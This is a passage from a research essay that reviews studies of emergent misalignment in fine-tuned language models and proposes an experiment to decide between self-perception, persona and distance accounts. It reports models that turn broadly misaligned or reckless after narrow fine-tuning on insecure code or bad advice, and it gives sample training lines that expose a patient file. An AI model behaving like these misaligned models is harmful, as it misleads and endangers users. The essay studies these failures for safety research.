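*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested a related inner cue, the model's knowledge that an answer is false. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the misalignment rate rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning.

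A stronger cue went with more harm, which seems to count against Bem's condition, although knowing the answer to a sum is different from having a firm view of one's own character. Knowledge also changes what the behaviour reveals, since someone who knowingly gives a false answer is lying rather than mistaken. Both accounts can use that explanation. Very wrong answers are also more surprising, so the model may simply have had to change more to learn them.

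A second experiment deals with part of this problem. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that a model had already learned and trained it on a false version of each, using two sets of answers. They produced the first set by telling a model to assert the falsehood, and the second by describing a world in which it was true. They removed these prompts before training. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the first set, misalignment was higher the more the trained model still represented the true fact internally (r = 0.96, excluding one outlier).

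The researchers attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true. Their explanation is closer to Festinger's than to Bem's, since the students in the one-dollar experiment also praised a task they knew was dull. However, the remaining belief and the misalignment were both measured after training, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

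### A persona subspace that predates the fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a representation of bad characters in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model generated a response under a neutral instruction, then processed that response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was identical both times, so any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker.

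Nadaf repeated this with many responses and kept the subspace, or set of directions, that captured most of the difference, using four directions from the model's 5,120-dimensional internal state. The subspaces for four unrelated subjects overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style.

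Nadaf then removed the subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the subspace to the activity of the untouched model while it answered questions. The misalignment rate rose with the dose, reaching 45.4% at the highest dose within the planned range, where nearly all answers were still coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced no misalignment.

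The random controls make it unlikely that any disturbance would have had the same effect, though the random subspace may have carried much less of the model's normal activity. A more serious problem is that the model also failed to learn the bad advice. Its score for giving such advice was 0.902 after ordinary fine-tuning and zero when the subspace was removed. If a model can't represent a reckless speaker, it may be unable to learn reckless advice, which would leave no bad behavior to spread to other topics. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment.

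The adding experiment avoids that problem and fits persona selection well. The subspace came from how the model reads speakers in general, not from anything it had concluded about itself. However, the subspace may not date from pretraining, because Nadaf took it from a model that had already had assistant training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the origin in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found internal features in four open-weight models that could raise misalignment to as much as 62% or nearly remove it. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

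Nadaf's evidence on intent is weaker. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code written for a class. The difference was about 7% of the push common to both and appeared in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. Since the code was identical, this suggests that apparent intent affects training from the start. But a first step on ordinary chat pushed the model more than one on insecure code. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the classroom version. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o.

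Kelley's idea of distinctiveness implies that someone who gives bad advice in four fields is more likely to have a bad character than someone who does so in one. Nadaf ran a test that bears on this, keeping the total amount of bad data the same but spreading it over four subjects. This made misaligned answers more probable than combining four separately trained models did. But the rate of misalignment in actual answers was 26.9%, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, and chance could explain that difference.

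### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject explanations based on personas and argue that fine-tuned models generalise from their training data to similar prompts. To test this, they collected 822 user prompts that another model, told to be evil, had answered harmfully. They recorded the internal activity each prompt produced in a model before fine-tuning, and measured how far that activity was from the average for the training prompts. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evilness.

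Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The Spearman correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. For the original models, the average was −0.07. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. The closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer, in every dataset except insecure code.

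The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code versions, although the content was meant to be the same. The test questions are ordinary conversation, which advice resembles more closely than code does.

The researchers tested the idea of an evil persona by comparing fine-tuned models with models that had only been prompted to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, distance and evilness correlated at −0.75 in the fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the prompted ones. They concluded that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona. But the −0.08 is an average over models whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69.

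This counts against a complete switch to an evil character, but persona selection does not require a complete switch. Anthropic denies that the assistant must be a single character that stays the same in every context. An instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, while a character learned from bad code might appear mainly in conversations that resemble coding. However, the distance account predicted this pattern, while persona selection only explains it after the fact.

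The distance account is also incomplete, because models trained on secure code are trained on the same requests, at the same distance from any test question, but don't become broadly misaligned. Distance can predict where harmful answers will appear once a model has learned something harmful, but it doesn't explain why training on flawed code leads a model to recommend crime rather than just write more flawed code.

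### Do the two studies conflict?

Li and colleagues also deny that misaligned models share a common direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. These results seem to contradict Nadaf's claim that one structure underlies misalignment in different subjects.

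Differences between models cannot explain all of this, because both studies used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the distance pattern appeared in that model too. But Li and colleagues compared directions only in two larger models.

The data explain more. Nadaf found that three models trained on bad advice had changed in nearly the same way, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for different kinds of advice. The two studies disagree mainly about code. Nadaf's evidence that code shares the structure comes from how the model processes reckless and cautious speakers before fine-tuning, not from a model made misaligned by training on insecure code.

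The studies also used different measures. Nadaf removed several directions at once, whereas Li and colleagues compared single directions taken from finished models. Two models could use perpendicular directions within the same subspace. Comparing those directions would show no similarity, but removing the whole subspace would remove both.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the directions for code and three kinds of bad advice in Qwen2.5-32B, after correcting for the tendency of directions in a model to look alike. The code and medical-advice directions overlapped by 0.27, and the other five pairs by only 0.03–0.12. This suggests loosely related bad characters with some common features. Removing the code direction from a model trained on medical advice did not reduce its misalignment, which agrees with Li and colleagues'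 findings.

Drake and Eberstadt also found that the misalignment rate depends on the training method. Training on insecure code gave a rate of 3.4% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and 0.3% when all the weights could change. Training on bad medical advice gave about 22% even when all the weights could change. They suggest that a model trained with a low-capacity method learns an unfamiliar task by reusing an existing bad persona, while a method with more capacity lets it learn the task separately. Data already close to broad misalignment produce it with either method.

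If that is right, personas and distance both belong in the explanation, and the two studies conflict mainly in how broad their conclusions are. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, and interventions on the persona can backfire. In a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the persona direction during training on medical advice raised the misalignment rate from about 24% to 50%. Nadaf used a different operation, removing the subspace completely rather than pushing the model the opposite way.

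### Lowered inhibitions

An informal study on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, proposed that emergent misalignment is a loss of restraint. In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code again and found the resulting model chatty and oddly human. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed a network of "empathy centers". When a user said she was Muslim and asked about God, it replied as if it were Muslim too. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning had broken the controls OpenAI added after pretraining, so the model had gone back to imitating what people write.

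They then sampled 100 responses from each model to prompts about religion and about acting drunk. GPT-4o judged the fine-tuned model's responses much more likely to be human. But they didn't test the models trained on secure code or on insecure code requested for a class, as one of the original researchers pointed out in a comment. Without those controls, the human tone could be a side effect of any fine-tuning on code. They also concede that the account does not explain misalignment caused by fine-tuning on sequences of numbers.

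Drake and Eberstadt made a version of the missing comparison, and their results count against this account. They measured how far fine-tuning moved the assistant-trained models back towards the model that existed before assistant training. Fine-tuning on secure code moved them about as far in that direction as fine-tuning on insecure code, whichever training method was used. Only fine-tuning on insecure code with LoRA also moved the model towards the persona direction and made it broadly misaligned. Losing some of the assistant training is therefore not enough to cause emergent misalignment, although it might make a bad persona easier to bring out.

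### Overtraining

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned its task. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two runs of each. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both runs.

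The researchers also tested checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Stopping there would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task in five of the seven. With GPT-4o, where they could not save checkpoints, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

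This is useful advice for anyone fine-tuning a model, but an incomplete explanation. The models trained on secure code had just as much training, so the length of training alone cannot be the cause. Misalignment that appears late is also compatible with an inference that builds up gradually. A "safe" checkpoint is one where the difference was not statistically significant, which doesn't rule out a small difference. Nadaf's results suggest that the push towards misaligned answers begins with the first training step.

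Bad medical advice is the hardest case for the account to explain. Training on it made all 12 models misaligned, at 38.6% progress on average instead of 93%. Stopping early never prevented the misalignment while keeping 90% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to reckless medical advice being close in meaning to test questions about safety and harm. Their explanation is reasonable, but it draws on the distance account.

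They also found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more (r = −0.60). They interpret this as the erosion of existing alignment, which supports the lowered-inhibitions account. The correlation fits poorly with Bem's condition if good initial behaviour reflects strong inner cues. But a better-aligned model also has more alignment to lose, and the correlation may just reflect how sensitive different models are to any fine-tuning.

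### Accounts against predictions

These accounts are hard to compare on existing evidence because each rests on its own combination of models, data and training methods, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tested eight open models on eight kinds of bad behaviour and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave badly in very different ways.

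The table therefore compares what the accounts predict, regardless of the current evidence. "Yes" means the account predicts the result, "no" means it implies the result will not occur, and "silent" means it makes no prediction. A question mark means the entry is disputed.

| Prediction | Self-perception | Persona selection | Lowered inhibitions | Overtraining | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
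| Bad answers given freely do more damage than the same answers given under orders | Yes | Yes | Silent | No? | Silent? |
| A good reason for the answers reduces the damage | Yes | Yes | Silent | No? | Silent? |
| Signs of malicious intent increase the damage | Yes | Yes | Silent | No? | Silent? |
| Bad answers do much less damage if another AI system gives them | Yes | Silent? | Silent | No | Silent |
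| Strong inner cues protect a model however long training lasts | Yes? | No | No | No | Silent |
| Blocking an existing representation of bad characters prevents the damage | Silent? | Yes | No | Silent | Silent? |
| Misalignment appears only after the model has learned the task | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes | Silent |
| Questions closer to the training data draw more harmful answers | Silent | Silent? | No? | Yes? | Yes |

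The overtraining account could be marked "silent" in the first three rows, because Schreiber and Goldstein compared only secure and insecure code. "No" seems fairer, since the answers and the amount of training stay the same. If an order or a good reason makes the answers easier to learn, the model will learn them sooner and train for longer afterwards, so the damage should even grow. The distance account is marked "silent" because rewording a request could move the training prompts closer to the test questions or further away, whatever the request means.

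Persona selection implies some difference when the answers are by another AI system, because they are mainly evidence about that system. It doesn't specify how much carries over to the assistant, so it doesn't predict "much less" damage. The "yes" for self-perception on inner cues follows from Bem's wording, but Bem gave no threshold for a strong cue, so a defender could always say that a model's cues were too weak.

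Self-perception theory makes no prediction about blocking because a model must represent its conclusion about itself somehow, but need not reuse a representation it already had for other characters. Li and colleagues might prefer a "no" for the distance account in that row, since they deny that misaligned models share a direction. The correlation they report between distance and evilness doesn't depend on whether they are right about this.

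The last row is disputed for three accounts. Persona selection allows context to affect which character appears, but does not predict which contexts bring out the bad one. If fine-tuning lowers inhibitions, harmful answers should appear wherever restraint used to prevent them, though a defender could say that restraint weakens most on prompts similar to the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein expect behaviour close in meaning to the training task to deteriorate first, but that prediction does not follow from training for too long.

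## An experiment that would separate the accounts

Nobody appears to have varied choice, justification and intent separately while keeping the training answers the same. An experiment could do this with 12 training sets, one for each combination of two levels of choice, three of justification and two of intent. Every set would contain the same 6,000 answers with insecure code, and only the text before each answer would differ. The model learns each answer from the text before it, so an excuse placed after the code could not change what the model learns from the code.

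### Twelve versions of one training set

Suppose a user asks for a function that copies a clinic's patient file, and the assistant's code sets the copy to mode 777, which on most servers lets every account read and change it. The table gives one sample line for each level of each factor, and lines within a factor have the same number of words.

| Factor | Level | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Offered | You may set the copy to mode 777 or leave it unchanged. |
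| Choice | Ordered | You must set the copy to mode 777, not leave it unchanged. |
| Justification | None | The copy belongs in the archive folder, next to last month's files. |
| Justification | Weak | Mode 777 would save me from typing my password again this afternoon. |
| Justification | Strong | Without mode 777, tonight's backup fails and the clinic loses every record. |
| Intent | Accident | Clinic manual: mode 777 keeps strangers away from the file. |
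| Intent | Knowing harm | Clinic manual: mode 777 gives strangers access to the file. |

The choice and justification lines belong in the user's request, and the line from the manual in a standing instruction that the user does not see. In the accident version, the manual is wrong and the assistant trusts it. In the other version, the assistant has read the warning and doesn't pass it on. If the request in that version gives a strong reason, the assistant knowingly exposes the file to save the records, which many people might forgive.

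A capable model has already learned what mode 777 does, so in the accident version it may treat the assistant as careless for believing the manual. Replacing mode 777 with an invented setting would avoid this problem, but then the model would have no evidence that the code is harmful.

These lines fit only one task. Another model would have to write equivalents for the other flaws, and people would have to check a sample of them.

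Every prompt in the 12 sets would also carry the label "The reply below is the work of this AI assistant." An extra arm would change the label to "The reply below is the work of another firm's AI." The model would still learn to produce the same code, but as a copy of another AI's work. Two such sets would be enough to start with, one offering a choice and one giving an order. In both, no reason would be given and the harm would be known. Bem's theory predicts that training on code labeled as another firm's will cause much less misalignment, and that offering a choice will make less difference under that label.

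### Keeping everything else equal

The 12 sets should start with the same loss, so that reduced learning cannot explain the results. *Conditional misalignment* provides direct evidence that predictability matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on answers at five levels of unfamiliarity, and the less predictable the answers were to the model, the more conditional misalignment they caused.

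Researchers should therefore write several hundred wordings for each of the 12 sets, measure the original model's loss on the answers under each wording, and keep a selection whose average loss matches across the sets. Both choice lines name mode 777, which should make matching easier. But the prompts should not describe the code too fully, because, as Riché and Warncke warn in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a prompt that asks for exactly what the training data teach leaves almost no loss to reduce, so the model learns very little.

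The loss also has to stay similar across the 12 sets during training. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules to find a model that had learned its narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. If one set ends with a higher loss than the others, its models will probably look safer for that reason alone.

The exact loss is easiest to measure on an open-weight model. But insecure code misaligned only a few of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, whereas bad medical advice misaligned all 12. If a pilot with code failed, the researchers could keep the design and rewrite the prompts for medical advice.

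Small differences in the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a seemingly minor property of the data without changing its meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The datasets in the proposed experiment should therefore match in formatting, vocabulary and the position of each line, as well as length.

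Three further training sets would serve as controls:

- **The original requests with insecure code**, to confirm that this model and procedure produce emergent misalignment at all.
- **The same requests and code with irrelevant facts added**, to show how much any extra text reduces misalignment. One of Riché and Warncke's irrelevant prompts was "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise."
- **Secure code with the wording of the 12 sets**, to show whether the wording causes harm without the flaw.

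The line that gives no reason is also a kind of placebo. It follows Tan and colleagues, who in *Inoculation Prompting* kept most of an effective prompt and replaced only the sentence about errors in the code.

Each trained model should answer the test questions in four contexts: an ordinary standing instruction that never appeared in training, the wording the model was trained with, the opposite wording, and a coding template. The first context needs an ordinary instruction, rather than none, because the markers around a standing instruction can themselves become a cue. Riché and Warncke note that a model trained with many different instructions can still behave differently when given none.

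The researchers must also fix the test questions, the judge and the threshold for a harmful answer because, as Domingues and colleagues point out, misalignment rates are sensitive to all three. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) scored the same 547,156 answers to medical and do-it-yourself questions in two ways. Their own method classified 25.4% of the answers as unsafe, while the method from the original insecure-code study classified 4.3% as misaligned. A difference of eight percentage points under the first method could be one or two points under the second.

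Averages over questions can also hide opposite trends. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmful answers to some questions became less common as they added more insecure code to a mixture, even though the overall rate rose. It would be safer to use more than the usual eight questions and to specify in advance that the overall average is the main result.

### Ratings before training

Bem had observers judge a participant's attitude, and the same method can turn self-perception theory into a prediction about the 12 training sets. Before any training, people who don't know the expected results would each read ten examples from one set. They would need a note explaining what the code does, because most people don't know what mode 777 means.

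They would then rate on nine-point scales how malicious, careless and well-meaning the author seems, and how likely the author is to harm somebody in an unrelated situation. To check that the sample lines work as intended, they would also rate how free the author was, how good the reason was and whether the author knew about the harm. If ratings have a standard deviation of two points, detecting a one-point difference between two sets takes about 63 people per set, or 756 in all.

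Models that haven't been trained on the examples should rate them too. The most relevant is the model the researchers plan to train, before that training, because Bem's theory depends on what that model would infer from the examples, which may differ from what people infer. The training data of models released since early 2025 may include text about emergent misalignment, so some of the models should be older. The researchers should state beforehand which ranking counts if people and models rank the sets differently.

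They would then register the predicted order, from most to least malicious author, before starting any training. Chance will swap sets with similar misalignment rates, so a rank correlation between the ratings and the rates is a more realistic test than an exact match. With 12 sets, the correlation has to exceed about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

This procedure prevents most after-the-fact adjustments to the theory. The ratings establish how strongly the behaviour points to a bad character, the prompts define the circumstances, and the unrelated test questions define the self as the assistant in all its conversations. If the original insecure-code set causes misalignment, a defender also can't explain a failed prediction by saying that this model's inner cues were too strong.

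The researchers would still have to choose how to combine the examples. If each example counts separately, the theory predicts hardly any difference in misalignment between sets whose authors seem at all malicious. The researchers should therefore specify in the registration that each set counts as one pattern of conduct, and predict that misalignment rises with rated malice.

A match, even a perfect one, would support accounts based on character in general, but it would not establish self-perception. The raters are asked what sort of author would write this code in this situation, and persona selection says that training favors that same sort of author. Bem's observer studies had a similar limitation. Telling the two accounts apart would therefore depend on the label naming another firm's AI.

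### How well such forecasts work now

Existing forecasts of emergent misalignment are moderately good at best. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on narrow data, such as unsafe medical advice, and varied the training settings. They found that the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject predicts the rate in other subjects. The relationship is close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve:

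Position of the rate elsewhere = intercept + slope × position of the rate in the training subject

For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was about 0.6. With an invented intercept of −0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 21% of the time. If the first rate rose to 84%, the second would rise to about 42%.

To test the line on a new model, the researchers fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the new model's average. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero. The typical error was about ten percentage points for both traits, which is larger than the eight-point effect the proposed experiment is meant to detect.

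These predictions also start from a rate measured after training, so they can't be made for an untested dataset. They don't use any judgement about the dataset's author.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to the observer method in *Alignment Forecasting*. They asked forecasters whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a particular fault, such as deception. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the fault appeared than to a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that only read some of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

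A more elaborate system scored 0.80. One model inspected the dataset and wrote a report, and another rated how coherent and deliberate the bad behaviour looked. A statistical formula combined these ratings with how common each fault usually is and how often the original model showed it. Without the ratings, the score was 0.74, so judgements about the data helped, but not by much.

This is encouraging for the observer method, but the comparison is loose. The model was not a naive observer, because it had read in its rating instructions that coherent bad characters and deliberate misbehaviour cause broad misalignment. The datasets also contained very different answers, while the 12 proposed sets differ only in a few lines before each answer. And Chen and colleagues measured faults with multiple-choice questions. A registered forecast for the 12 sets would be harder to get right than any of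 these, although it needs to cover only the order of the rates and not their size.

### How many training runs

The unit of analysis should be the training run. Two runs on the same data can produce quite different models, and asking one model more questions doesn't show how much the next run would differ. Suppose each of eight models gives 800 answers, and 20% of all the answers are harmful. Treating the 6,400 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, but if the underlying rate of harmful answers has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the true standard error is about 1.8 points.

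Suppose two sets produce misalignment rates of 20% and 12%. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the normal approximation gives:

Runs per set = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² ÷ (20 − 12)² ≈ 6.1

This rounds up to 7 runs per set. The approximation gives a slightly low number for such small samples, so 8 is safer, which makes 96 runs for the 12 sets. The two sets credited to another firm's AI and the three controls would add 40 runs.

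The standard deviation of 5 points is an assumption. Dubiński and colleagues trained between 3 and 10 models per condition, and the results sometimes varied widely between models. After the training with Hitler's biography, some models never called themselves Hitler in response to one test prompt, while others did so 90% of the time. That was a single question about a name, so an average over many questions should vary less. But if the standard deviation were 10 points, each set would need 25 runs, so a pilot should estimate it first.

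The pilot should also check that misalignment is high enough for a reduction to be detectable. The 20% figure comes from GPT-4o trained on flaws that nobody had mentioned. The user at least mentions the setting in all 12 proposed sets, so misalignment may be low in every one. The researchers could train on the set with the worst apparent motives before paying for the other 11.

Averaging over several sets gives a more precise estimate than comparing two individual sets. Each level of choice appears in six sets, or 48 runs, so the experiment could detect an average effect of choice of about 3 points. Each level of justification has 32 runs, so the experiment could detect an average difference between two levels of about 3.5 points.

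Discounting implies that choice should matter more when the assistant knows about the harm than when it makes an honest mistake, since an accident is weak evidence of motive. Testing this interaction takes more runs because it compares two differences, which doubles the variance. With four single sets, detecting an 8-point gap between the two differences takes 13 runs per set, and detecting a 4-point gap takes 50. If results are averaged over the three levels of justification, the planned 96 runs could detect a gap of about 6 points.

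A non-significant result is not evidence that two rates are equal, so an equivalence test is a better method. It checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a stated margin. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used this test, with a margin of 3 percentage points, to show that inoculation worked equally well on differently pretrained models. With 48 runs at each level and the assumed standard deviation, the proposed experiment would have about an 80% chance of showing that choice changes the rate by less than 3 points, if it truly has no effect. Eight runs per set are far too few to show this for any two sets.

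### What each result would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Misalignment follows the ratings, and another AI's code does much less damage | Favours self-perception, though persona selection allows it |
| Misalignment follows the ratings, and another AI's code does about as much damage | Favours persona selection over self-perception |
| All 12 sets cause similar misalignment, although the ratings differ clearly | Counts against self-perception and persona selection |
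| Differences follow the remaining differences in loss, and not the ratings | Favours reduced learning |
| Irrelevant facts reduce misalignment as much as excuses do, and any wording close to the training text restores it | Favours distance from the training data |
| Misalignment is near zero in all 12 sets, or raters see no difference between them | Settles nothing |

The third result would be the most damaging for self-perception. Its defenders would have agreed that the authors looked different, and the original insecure code would have shown that the model could become misaligned. Because the raters would already have confirmed that the choice looked free, the reason looked good and the harm looked intended, it would be harder to argue, as Greenwald's argument implies a defender could, that the prompts failed to create the right conditions. If the raters had judged the obedient author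 less harshly, a clear reversal, in which ordered code caused more misalignment than freely chosen code, would be just as damaging.

Equal misalignment in all 12 sets would fit both overtraining and lowered inhibitions. Testing saved checkpoints could help separate them, since only overtraining predicts that misalignment will appear late. If harmful answers appeared from the start, lowered inhibitions would be the better explanation. It would gain further support if the models also began to behave more as they did before assistant training, and if training on secure code caused less of this change.

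Reduced learning is harder to rule out, because the losses will never match perfectly. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changes in learning rate or training time mostly move a model along a single line, so that less harm elsewhere comes with less harm in the training subject. This line provides an additional check. If ordered code caused less broad misalignment only because the model had learned less, its results should lie on the same line as those for freely chosen code. If the models wrote equally insecure code but one group gave fewer harmful answers elsewhere, the order to write it would have changed how the behaviour spread. Nobody has tested whether the line holds when only the prompts change, so the researchers would have to fit it to their own models at several learning rates.

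The opposite wording is the most useful test of the distance account. A model trained under orders might become harmful again when a test prompt gives it an order. This could be because it responds to orders or because it recognises the phrasing. If an offer in similar words has the same effect, phrasing is the better explanation. The researchers could also record hidden states, as Kwon and colleagues did, and check whether those states predict the harmful answers better than the ratings do.

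The label naming another AI could also confound the experiment. A model might learn that it writes bad code only when copying, and stay harmless elsewhere because the copied examples all carry a distinctive cue, which would look like the first result in the table. The researchers would need to test those models with the label present, and compare them with models whose label credits the code to the same assistant on an earlier date. If both labels reduced harmful behavior equally, the reduction would be explained by copying rather than by who wrote the code.

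Mixed results are more likely than any of these patterns. If intent mattered but choice and justification did not, the ratings might still correlate well with misalignment, because most of the variation in both could come from intent. A high correlation would then overstate the theory's success, since only one of the three predicted effects had appeared. The researchers should therefore register a separate prediction for each factor as well as the overall order.
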